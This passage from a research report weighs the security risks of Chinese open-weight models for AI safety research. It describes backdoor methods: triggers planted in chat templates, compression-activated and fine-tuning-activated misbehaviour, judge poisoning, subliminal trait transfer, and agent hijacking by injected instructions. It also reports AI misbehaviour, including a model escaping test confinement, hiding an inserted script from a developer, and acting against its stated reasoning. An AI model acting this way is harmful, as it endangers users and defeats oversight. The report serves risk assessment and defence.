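*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes newer tests of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder by Hirundo, a company that sells fixes for such problems. Apps that the model wrote for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. When the customer was a group campaigning for democracy in Hong Kong, apps were 28% more likely to expose each user's private data to all the others. These are relative figures too, and the first cannot show whether the model did worse than usual for the Americans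 or better than usual for the Chinese. Another comparison partly answers this, because when the prompt also asked for secure code, the US contractor's apps were 27% more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral customer.

Hirundo then altered the model to remove its alignment with the Communist Party, and all three gaps disappeared. The altered model built working apps as often as the original on ten other coding tasks. These results fit the side-effect explanation. A separate backdoor would have been more likely to survive, although the alteration could have weakened it by accident. Hirundo has a commercial interest in both finding and solving the problem, so an independent test would provide much stronger evidence.

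The DeepSeek and Qwen results also differ. According to Tom's Hardware, R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients, while Qwen3-Coder did worse for an American contractor. If both developers were following one instruction to weaken American software, R1 should not have favoured Americans. Political training at two companies, however, could easily have had different side effects.

No one has publicly confirmed the CrowdStrike result either. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by a researcher who posts as gersonkroiz, tested two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and found no noticeable difference. The result didn't change when the grader was given simpler yes-or-no questions about particular flaws, or when the test used 282 samples from an established test set that relies on conventional code analysis instead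 of a language model.

This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per condition, a test would detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% only about three times in ten. In the attempt that copied CrowdStrike's grading scale, 85% of answers counted as vulnerable without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. The researchers also had no background in security, and CrowdStrike had not published all the details of its method.

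On balance, a side effect explains the coding results better than sabotage does, though the evidence does not rule out sabotage. Either cause could leave a Tibetan organisation with a website that has no working login, but the cause affects which precautions make sense. A developer has no reason to hide a side effect it doesn't know about, so ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding it.

Public reactions have often overlooked this distinction. Uren quotes the Republican congressman Darin LaHood, who took CrowdStrike's research to show that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" against American security. OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, cites discussion of "sleeper agent" behaviour as a reason to class a similar report as an incident. A deliberately trained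 sleeper agent could write worse code after certain words, but so could a model with an unintended bias.

### Replaying the Qwen upload

The upload commands that Cohere observed in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would be stronger evidence if they were deliberate, because it is obvious who would benefit from stolen data. Three days after Cohere published its findings, another security company, Check Point, tried to find out what had happened by replaying the moment of the upload 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026).

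Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the destinations of the model's attempted uploads varied. That counts against a simple planted routine, because whoever planted it would need the data to arrive somewhere they could read it. A model that invents plausible addresses, perhaps after seeing many Alibaba Cloud addresses in training, would produce more varied destinations. The data was also worthless, since the model tried to send a test string.

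When Cohere asked for a detection rule, the model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would not use tools, then immediately tried to use one. Researchers therefore can't rely on the model's written reasoning to warn them of its actions. But this mismatch is a reliability problem that could come from confusion as easily as from a backdoor.

### CAISI's evaluations and agent hijacking

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models. Its most widely quoted result is about agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

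In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as agents on leading US models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and sent out users' login credentials. R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

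A researcher who lets such an agent read web pages or other people's code gives anyone who can write to those sources a possible way into the researcher's systems. This weakness is not evidence of a backdoor, because an attacker needs no connection to DeepSeek to exploit it. Criminals, rival companies and Western intelligence services can all do so, and Chinese users of the model are also at risk.

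Carelessness is enough to explain this result, without any intent to leave the model weak. Training a model to resist hijacking takes effort, and a company may have put that effort elsewhere. It is also possible that a developer would leave a model weak on purpose, because it could easily pass the weakness off as carelessness.

American models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but had many more successes against some than others.

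CAISI's 2026 evaluations also show that Chinese models differ in how well they resist attacks. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI placed 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and none hijacked the model. CAISI then used an automated system to tailor attacks to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this than the other open-weight models, which included Chinese ones, but fewer than the closed American models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one route of attack.

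In the comparison with American models, the US companies' models ran with their additional protective systems switched on, while the Chinese models ran without any, as they would if somebody downloaded and hosted them. The results fairly represent what a laboratory gets when it installs GLM-5.2 without further protection, but they don't show how much of the difference between the American and Chinese models lies in the weights.

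The other two evaluations add little on this point. CAISI (2026) measured only the capability and cost of the version of DeepSeek V4 Pro available in April 2026, and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest US models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. These results are relevant to what a malicious user could do with Kimi K3, but not to whether Moonshot hid anything in it.

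None of these evaluations reports a search for backdoors. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford correctly objects that CAISI's 2025 report contains no evidence of one, but the report doesn't show that backdoors are absent either. An August 2026 article in Just Security overstates the case against Chinese models. It treats hijacking, jailbreaks, backdoors and ideological alignment as measurable properties and concludes that no Chinese model would come close to passing a standard for them. But GLM-5.2 did well on one of the four, and nobody has a test that reliably detects backdoors.

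An agent's unexpected behaviour is no better a guide to its national origin. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 escaped confinement during a cybersecurity test but did not try to hack anything, unlike agents from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Semafor adds that this may not make Kimi K3 safer, since the answers to its test were freely available online. If escaping from a test environment were evidence of a plot by the developer, the American companies would be under more suspicion than Kimi's developer.

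### HiddenLayer's analysis of DeepSeek-R1

People who think the backdoor risk is overblown often cite HiddenLayer, an American AI security company. Gradient Flow's newsletter *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that HiddenLayer's analysis of R1 found no evidence of country-specific backdoors or vulnerabilities, but HiddenLayer's own publications make narrower claims.

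Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSh\*t*, examined the files that DeepSeek published. The weights were in the safetensors format, which stores only numbers, but running the model required a setting that allows Python code from the download page to run on the user's machine. They read this code and found nothing overtly malicious, but warned that DeepSeek could change it at any time and that modified copies from other people might contain something else. They also tried to manipulate the model with prompts and found that two-year-old jailbreaks still worked. They did not report any search for a trigger in the weights.

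In a second analysis, *DeepSeek-R1 Architecture*, Evans (2025) examined R1's computational graph, which sets out the model's mathematical operations and the order in which they run. This kind of inspection could reveal an added component, such as one that checks each input for a secret code. From this analysis, Evans created a signature that lets companies recognise R1 on their own systems, and tested it on nearly 50,000 other public models.

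A trained backdoor adds no operations to the graph, because it changes only the weights that the operations use. R1's graph, for example, is almost identical to V3's even though DeepSeek trained R1 further to improve its reasoning, so the graph could not have shown what that training did. HiddenLayer's work makes malicious code in the original download much less likely, but it provides almost no evidence about a trained backdoor like those in *Sleeper Agents* or one written directly into the weights.

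HiddenLayer's recommendations are more useful to research institutions than its supposed all-clear. Martin and colleagues advised against using R1 in any production environment, even on a company's own machines, until security specialists had examined it further, but they strongly encouraged research on the model in controlled environments.

### The record of confirmed cases

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a developer planting a backdoor in a major open-weight model, Chinese or Western. Confirmation here means a trigger that others can reproduce and evidence that the developer planted it deliberately. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) summarises reporting by Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World, who reached the same conclusion about major Chinese models in August. The later Hirundo and Cohere findings do not meet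 this standard.

The lack of a confirmed backdoor is reassuring only to the extent that the public would be likely to learn of one. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese developers have made 50 major releases, that each had a probability p of containing a backdoor, and that any backdoor had a probability d of becoming public by now. If the releases are independent, the chance of no confirmed case is (1 − pd)^50.

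| Share of releases with a backdoor | Chance of no confirmed case if d = 5% | If d = 20% | If d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 10% | 78% | 36% | 8% |

If half of all backdoors were discovered, the clean record would be strong evidence against the idea that one release in ten has one. If only one in 20 were discovered, the clean record would be unsurprising even if one release in ten had a backdoor. Releases by the same company are also not independent, which further weakens any inference from the clean record.

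The value of d differs greatly between kinds of backdoor. Thousands of people run, modify and examine these models, so somebody would probably have noticed a backdoor that is often triggered in ordinary use or sends data to a fixed address. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore good evidence that such backdoors are rare, but poor evidence about a backdoor with an obscure trigger that its owner is saving for a crisis, because that kind would leave no incidents to investigate until somebody used it.

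The lack of a known case of sabotage therefore doesn't establish that Chinese weights are safe, but it does put the burden of proof on supporters of a ban on offline research. They have to argue from what a developer could do and what the Chinese state might want, and show that the resulting risk is large enough to matter when the model has no way to act.

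## How the risk changes with the use

The same backdoor can be harmless on a disconnected laptop and disastrous in a program that controls a company's cloud account. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. Exposure means everything a harmful output could reach in a given use, including files, passwords, networks, other models and the conclusions of the research.

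### From backdoor to loss

A backdoor causes a loss only if the model has one, the trigger occurs and the resulting output reaches something valuable. The expected loss over, say, a year of use is therefore:

Expected loss = P(backdoor) × P(trigger occurs in this use) × P(the output reaches something valuable) × size of the loss

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If one backdoor could cause several kinds of loss, the total is the sum of the products for each kind.

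P(backdoor) is the risk of a backdoor that remains after any checks, such as the 1.4% in the earlier audit example. It depends on who trained the model and who has handled the files since, and it stays the same whatever the researcher uses the model for. Arguments about China mostly concern this factor.

The probability that a model encounters a trigger depends on what goes into the model and who can choose that input. A researcher who uses a fixed list of sentences is unlikely to include a rare trigger phrase by accident, whereas an agent that reads web pages can come across one that an attacker put there.

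Some triggers for harmful behaviour are ordinary steps in research. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, trained models to behave normally as downloaded but misbehave once a user compresses them or merges them with another model. During training, they altered copies of the weights to imitate the effects of compression and merging, and taught the harmful behaviour only to those copies. They tested four models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, three harmful behaviours and 13 ways of changing a model. The attack succeeded at least 20% of the time in 137 of the 156 combinations. Many researchers run compressed copies because the originals don't fit on their hardware. If a laboratory audits only the original, it could miss harmful behaviour in the compressed copy it runs.

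A model's output can affect something valuable if a person or a program acts on it. A number in a spreadsheet can affect a research conclusion, while a command can affect every file that the user's account can open. How likely that is depends largely on network access, permissions and human review, all of which the researcher can partly control.

Losses range from a wasted afternoon to the theft of unpublished research. Some, such as a false finding that other laboratories rely on, are hard to measure in money.

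### Six uses

The table shows what a backdoor in the weights could do in six common uses.

| Use | What it could steal | What it could damage | What it could falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading activations offline | Nothing | Almost nothing | Measurements on prompts that contain the trigger |
| Fine-tuning and building model organisms | Private training data, if outsiders can later query the model | Models that other people build from the published one | Findings about what the training did |
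| Judging answers or generating training data | Nothing directly | Models that learn from the data | Scores and the conclusions based on them |
| Running code that the model wrote | Files the program can read, if the machine has a connection | Files the program can change | Anything the code computes |
| Agentic use inside a sandbox | The sandbox's contents, if there is a way out | The sandbox's contents | Logs and results inside the sandbox |
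| Agentic use with credentials and internet access | Accounts, private data and unpublished research | Cloud systems, code repositories and other people's computers | Any record that the agent can edit |

Interpretability researchers who record activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, often ignore the text that the model produces. On an offline machine, nothing executes that text or sends it elsewhere, so a backdoor designed to steal data or sabotage software would fail. A prompt containing the backdoor's trigger could still cause unusual activations and distort the measurements.

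Fine-tuning can itself trigger behaviour hidden in a model. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) prepared a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that initially complied with 3% of harmful requests. After training on harmless maths problems, it complied with 95%, compared with 24% for an ordinary copy given the same training. A safety researcher who unknowingly used the prepared model would greatly overestimate how much maths training weakens refusals. The effect depended on the training data. Another small model, prepared to insert advertisements, did so in 65% of its answers after maths training but in fewer than 1% after training on general instructions.

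Fine-tuning on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that a backdoor in a model for agents persisted through further training on clean examples of the same tasks. A detection method that examines changes in the weights flagged every malicious case, but also at least 97% of the harmless ones.

To steal a researcher's fine-tuning data through a backdoored model, an attacker must be able to query the model after fine-tuning. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, trained models to respond to a secret instruction by repeating the questions later used to fine-tune them. In one realistic setting, they recovered 76.3% of 5,000 questions exactly. The attack relies on a common default setting that trains the model on the questions as well as the answers. An attacker can't query a model organism that stays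 on an offline machine, but might be able to extract data from one that researchers publish.

A model used as a judge grades other models' answers, and one that generates training data writes examples for another model to learn from. Neither task gives the model a way to steal anything if its machine is offline. But a judge reads text that other people's models wrote, so outsiders may be able to supply the trigger. Researchers also copy the scores and the training data to other machines.

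Code that the model wrote usually runs with the permissions of the person who starts it. It can read or delete that person's files, miscalculate a result and, on a connected machine, send data elsewhere. Reading the code first should reveal an obvious upload command, but a subtle security flaw is easy to miss. The risk also changes when a colleague copies the file to another machine.

An agent runs many commands in a row, often without anyone reading them first. In a sandbox, the possible loss depends on what the sandbox contains and whether it connects to anything outside. Researchers often leave some connection open so that the agent can install software or look things up. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, October 2026) showed that weights alone can make an agent with a network connection leak data. The word "sandbox" also covers setups with no connection and no real passwords,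 which are much closer to running code offline.

An agent with credentials, such as passwords or access keys, can do whatever those credentials allow. It can copy a private repository or delete a database, and the commands may look like normal work. The agent hijacking that CAISI measured is also most dangerous when an agent has credentials, and it doesn't require a backdoor. Using a model from a more trusted developer would therefore remove only part of the risk.

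The order of the six uses is a rule of thumb. For example, a judge whose scores a company uses to decide which model to release can do more harm than an agent solving toy problems in an empty sandbox.

### Code and instructions outside the weights

A downloaded model usually comes with other files, and some of these can cause harm even if the weights are clean, such as code that runs when the model loads. Formats that store only numbers keep such code out of the weight file, but some models also need separate Python files that define their layers.

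*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepSeek-R1 as its example. The setting that HiddenLayer found R1 to require runs custom code from the model's repository with the user's own permissions, before the user sends a prompt. The study found such code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million model repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. An automatic scan flagged weaknesses in 7.7% of those repositories, but most were minor, and a weakness may come from carelessness rather than malice.

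Leaving the setting off has not always been enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws in a popular model-loading library that let a repository run its code without the user's permission. The library checked for custom code before it loaded the files, so an attacker could add code between the two steps. Hugging Face fixed these flaws in May 2026.

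Code that runs when a model is loaded can do harm without a trigger in a prompt and without anyone acting on the model's output. An interpretability team that loads a model on a connected machine that stores passwords is exposed, even if it only reads activations. A team that works offline is also exposed if it first opens the model on an ordinary laptop to see whether it runs. Researchers can read this code, however, unlike a backdoor in the weights.

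The other channel is the chat template, a short program that converts a conversation into the text format the model expects. It runs every time someone sends a message. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) added a few lines that inserted a hidden instruction ahead of the conversation whenever the user's message contained a certain phrase. The phrase "please answer precisely" triggered an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. For example, a model answered that Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become a doctor, when he had wanted him to become a priest. Average accuracy across 18 models fell from 90% to 15%, although the weights had not changed. Without the phrase, accuracy barely changed.

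In another of their tests, the phrase "make it production ready" led a coding agent working on a web application to add a line that loaded the attacker's script. The agent did not mention the line in its explanation to the developer. The theft happened later, in the browser of a person who opened the finished application.

The attacker in these experiments redistributes a model and needs no connection to its developer. Developers usually publish full-precision weights, and other people turn them into GGUF files, which combine compressed weights with a template. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files, and poisoned templates passed the site's automatic scans. An unofficial copy of Llama is as vulnerable to this attack as an unofficial copy of Qwen. Researchers can check for tampering by comparing a template with the developer's original, or avoid the template by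 feeding plain text straight into the model.

### When the loss is a false result

Running a model on an isolated machine can keep data from leaving it, but won't prevent wrong answers like those Fogel and colleagues reported.

A judge model that favors certain answers can make a study's findings false. *BadJudge* (2025) describes an attack in which someone inserts a trigger phrase into training examples that deserve top marks, so that the judge learns to associate the phrase with a high score. A model that includes the phrase in all its answers can then get high scores it doesn't deserve. In safety research, such a judge could rate harmful answers from one developer's models as safe while scoring other developers' models accurately.

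If the judge misgrades only rarely, checking some of its grades by hand may not reveal the errors. For example, if it misgrades 1% of answers, a random sample of 85 (the number that CrowdStrike compared with a person's grades) would contain no misgraded answers about 43% of the time.

Training data generated by a model can pass on that model's traits even when nobody can see them in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a preference for an animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and trained a "student" model on them, and the student acquired the preference. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the preference transferred when the two models shared a base model, but not when their base models differed, as with GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

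*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the theory behind this condition. If two models start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's output tends to move the student's weights in the same direction as the teacher's weights moved. The student then picks up other things the teacher learned, even if the output is unrelated to them.

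Backdoors can spread in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number sequences the teacher generated. The student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and to none with a man's name. It learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, which carry more information than the numbers alone. Training on only the numbers also passed on the backdoor, but it took 4.5 million sequences.

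Later experiments still find that transfer depends largely on a shared base model, though one found a weak effect without it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on these, a Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an American model family, for three animals.

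Tang and colleagues did find transfer between different families of small models, but it was far weaker than when teacher and student were the same model. When both were the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any untreated student did, typically by about 35 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, only 14% did, typically by 2.5 points.

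Ordinary prose seems to carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), teacher models wrote short answers with a hidden bias towards a target such as the United Kingdom. Filters then discarded any answer that matched one of about 100 word patterns or that another model rated as even slightly favourable to the target. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites this as a case of transfer across model families.

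*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as fragile. The Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the standing instruction used in training, but in only 13% without it, close to the original 9%. The effect also disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues still found it in a small model after full training.

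The shared-base condition limits the danger from Chinese models, because the student most likely to inherit a backdoor from Qwen is another Qwen model, which probably has the backdoor already. Subliminal transfer adds risk mainly when a researcher trains a Western model on Qwen's output, and the evidence for transfer there is weaker, at least for training data made of numbers. It could also add risk when a researcher trains Qwen's base model on text from the finished assistant, if the developer planted the backdoor between those two stages.

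A model might also behave differently when somebody studies it. The wording of a well-known benchmark could trigger good behaviour, so that the model refuses harmful requests in the test and complies with them elsewhere. Interpretability research has some protection against this because software outside the model records the activations, so they accurately show what the model computed on a given prompt, whether or not it has a backdoor. Researchers could still go wrong by assuming that the model works the same way on other prompts, or that other models do.

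Working offline keeps the researcher's computers and data nearly safe, but it doesn't necessarily protect the conclusions, which reach other people when the researcher publishes them. A saboteur who wanted to plant a useful false result would have to guess, before the model's release, what people would study. That makes the attack speculative, although popular benchmarks and research on refusals are easy to predict.

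Repeating the experiment on another developer's model would expose most planted results, but researchers don't always do this. For example, all the successful transfers that Dubiński and colleagues list used Qwen models. Repeating the experiment is worthwhile even if no backdoor exists, because a finding may hold only for Qwen for other reasons.

### Two teams with the same model

Suppose two teams use the same Chinese model. One reads activations on an offline machine, and the worst likely outcome is a false published result that wastes other people's work. The other runs a coding agent with internet access and credentials for the laboratory's cloud account, which an attacker could empty.

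| Factor | Offline interpretability team | Coding-agent team |
|---|---|---|
| P(backdoor) | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| P(trigger occurs) | 5% | 30% |
| P(output reaches something valuable) | 10% | 50% |
| Size of the loss | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected loss | $14 | $4,200 |

The interpretability team has about one chance in 14,000 of a loss, and the coding team about one in 480. Because the coding team's loss would also be ten times as large, its expected loss is about 300 times as high. That ratio doesn't depend on the probability of a backdoor, which is the same for both teams. People who disagree about Alibaba's or DeepSeek's intentions can therefore agree on which team needs the stricter precautions.

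If the coding team switches to a model with only a 0.1% chance of a backdoor, the team's expected loss falls to $300, which is still about 21 times the interpretability team's expected loss with the Chinese model. Outsiders could also still hijack the agent, a risk that the calculation leaves out.

The result is sensitive to the other guesses. The two expected losses would be equal if a false result cost $60 million and everything else stayed the same. A cost that high is implausible for most interpretability papers, but conceivable for a flawed safety method that many companies adopt.

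### An offline project that runs the model's code

The risk is harder to judge when a team studies Qwen's activations offline, which is the safest of the six uses, but also runs an analysis script that Qwen wrote. Even on a machine with no network connection, that script can delete files or change the results.

The project also loses the main protection that interpretability research has against falsified results. The recorded activations are still accurate, but the model under study wrote the script that interprets them. The script could leave out inconvenient measurements or mislabel a group of prompts, either deliberately or through an innocent programming error. The request for the script may also make a trigger more likely, since it probably names the model under study and describes what the team hopes to find.

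In the numerical example, the team might now face a 20% chance that the trigger occurs and a 50% chance that the output affects the published result. The expected loss rises from $14 to $280, still well below the coding team's $4,200. But if a colleague later runs the script on a server with cloud credentials, the possible loss rises to $2 million and the expected loss to $2,800, even though the model never left the offline machine.

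## What safety research would lose, and what could replace it

The case for a ban depends on what researchers would lose as well as on the risk they would avoid. Nobody appears to have published a count of the safety papers that use Chinese models. Existing counts cover downloads, AI research in general or all of science, and they suggest different levels of reliance on Chinese developers among Western researchers.

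### How much researchers use Chinese models

Judging by downloads, reliance on Chinese models looks overwhelming. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, the Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, the American ones 723 million and the European ones 163 million. Qwen alone accounted for 942 million. The report also counted derivatives, which are models made by adapting a published one, usually through fine-tuning. Of the new derivatives uploaded in February 2026, 69% were based on Qwen and 11% on Llama. This measure is closer to what researchers do than a raw download count.

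However, Hugging Face counts a download whenever a program requests a model's files, including during automated software tests. Programmers tend to run these tests on small models, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of all downloads. Lambert and Brand get a different result when they sort the models by size. In May 2026, American models were the most downloaded in all four size classes between 7 billion and 250 billion parameters. These were two versions of Llama and the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Chinese models led only among the smallest and largest models.

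Published papers are better evidence than downloads of which models researchers use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and used trained classifiers to exclude papers that only mentioned a language model, which left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used one. Among the 2026 papers that used more than one model family, 62.1% used Qwen, compared with 64.6% for OpenAI's GPT models, 41.3% for Llama and 26.2% for DeepSeek. Dunivin treats papers that use more than one family as a rough proxy for research on AI itself, so these figures probably come closest to showing what safety researchers use.

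A large share of this use comes from China. Dunivin estimated how often authors chose each kind of model in papers that used a single family, adjusting for field and date. In 2026, authors at Chinese institutions chose a Chinese open-weight model in 37.1% of such papers. Authors with no visible link to China chose one in 9.2%, and an open-weight model from elsewhere in 18.5%. The estimate is rough because Dunivin could find the authors' countries for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone. There is no similar breakdown for papers that used several families, but Western researchers probably include Qwen in a comparison much more often than they build a whole study on it.

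Two smaller counts also suggest a more modest reliance. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reports WIRED's analysis of more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. More than 60 papers by US authors involved Qwen, while Llama was a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions. Keenable's *Llama remains research’s dominant open model* (2026), an automatically generated count, found Llama in 1.92% of the titles and abstracts of AI papers in the summer of 2026 and Qwen in 1.30%. Titles and abstracts are a poor guide to use, though, because a paper that tests six models rarely names them all there.

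The available figures on safety research show what kind of work was done but not which models were used. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 safety papers published from 2020 to 2025. Interpretability was the largest area, at 34.9% of papers, and 37.6% of all papers analysed a model's internals, which usually requires the weights. In the related field of agent security, *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found Llama in half of 274 papers, and 102 of them tested it directly.

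At least a third of safety research therefore depends on open weights, but those weights don't have to be Chinese. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) identified 258 papers from 2019 to 2024, a few of them counted twice, that used a model in a way that required its weights. Two thirds fine-tuned a model and 27% examined a model's internals. Only 17 used Qwen. The sample included no DeepSeek models and favoured older, highly cited papers, so it cannot measure reliance today. But it shows that researchers did this kind of work well for years, mostly with GPT-2, Llama and Mistral.

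### What researchers get from these families

Chinese models became popular for practical reasons. Qwen's main attraction is its range of sizes. To test whether larger models are better at recognising harmful requests, a researcher can compare Qwen3 models of different sizes, which are otherwise much more alike than models from different families. Comparing an 8-billion-parameter Llama with a 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss would not settle the question, because they also differ in training data and design.

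*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) examined 23 open-weight models, 14 of which were Chinese models from the Qwen3 family. Without them, the study would have had nine models, all from Meta and OpenAI and none smaller than 8 billion parameters.

Researchers also want base models, which have had only pretraining. If a behaviour appears in the assistant but not in the base model, later training must have introduced it. The study's list of models includes Qwen3 base versions at four sizes up to 14 billion parameters but none for gpt-oss. But *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* notes that Alibaba withheld the base versions of Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model and its largest model.

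A permissive licence lets researchers modify a model and publish the result, so other groups can test their methods on the same model organism. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists DeepSeek under the MIT licence and Qwen under Apache 2.0, both of which allow almost anything. This used to be a clear advantage over Llama, whose licence adds conditions, but gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 now also use Apache 2.0. Some Chinese licences have become stricter. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, for example, requires larger companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement.

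DeepSeek-R1 also gave researchers a capable model that wrote out its full reasoning before answering. Developers of closed models often show users only a summary of the reasoning. With R1 and the smaller models trained on its answers, researchers could read the full reasoning, change a sentence in the middle, and record the model's internal activity at the same time.

Finally, the strongest Chinese models are close to the frontier. Some behaviour that worries safety researchers, such as a model carrying out a long plan or noticing that it is being tested, is hard to study in weak models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models become able to handle tasks of a given length about four and a half months after closed models do. Until October 2026, anyone who wanted an open model that close to the frontier had to use a Chinese one.

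### Whether Western models could have served in four studies

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. Models trained on secure code did not do this, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user requested it for a computer security class. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

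The main finding came from GPT-4o, an American model, but OpenAI does not release its weights. Researchers who wanted to find out what had changed inside the model needed an open one, and Qwen2.5-Coder showed the effect more clearly than the Mistral models in the study. That gap soon closed when Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), used improved training datasets, including one of bad medical advice, to produce the effect in Llama and Gemma as well as in Qwen models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A ban on Qwen would have slowed this line of research by some months but would not have prevented it.

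In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues studied which sentences in a model's reasoning determine its answer. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. For each sentence in its reasoning about a maths problem, they had the model restart from that point 100 times and compared the final answers it reached with and without the sentence. Sentences that set out a plan or went back to reconsider an earlier step had an unusually large influence, while those that carried out calculations had less.

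When DeepSeek published its R1 reasoning models in January 2025, few Western open-weight models could have replaced them. Now several could, including gpt-oss and Olmo 3, a reasoning model that the American non-profit Ai2 released in November 2025. Losing access to R1 would therefore have been serious then, but would be a small loss for a project that starts today.

The third study, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) by Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, used Chinese censorship to test ways to get a model to reveal information it has learned to hide. Researchers usually test such methods on model organisms trained to keep an invented secret, which may be easier to uncover than information a model comes to hide through ordinary development. Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong but occasionally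 answer correctly, so they evidently contain the correct information.

Three methods increased truthful answers most reliably: leaving out the usual chat format, showing the model a few examples of honest answers first, and fine-tuning it on general examples of honesty. The strongest methods also worked on DeepSeek-R1, but none eliminated the false answers. Asking the censored model whether its own answer was true caught lies almost as well as asking an uncensored model.

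No Western model seems to have been a suitable substitute in this study. Western models also withhold information, for example about making weapons, but they mostly refuse openly, so there is no lie to detect. The study needed a capable model whose training by its developer encouraged false statements that outsiders could check against the historical record. A model organism can imitate this behavior, but the main purpose of the study was to avoid relying on imitations.

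*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) is probably more typical of current practice. The study found that system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, did more to make models inclined to refuse in general than to help them tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It used closed models from American companies and six open-weight models: two versions of Gemma 4, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, Qwen3.6, and two models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama.

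The open-weight models in the study ran on Princeton University's computers. If Princeton had banned Chinese models, the study could still have gone ahead with the three from Google and NVIDIA. It would have covered fewer developers and lost its largest open-weight model, which has 70 billion parameters, but its research question would have been the same.

These four studies are not a representative sample, but only one depended on a feature unique to Chinese models, and the two that once had few alternatives to those models now have more.

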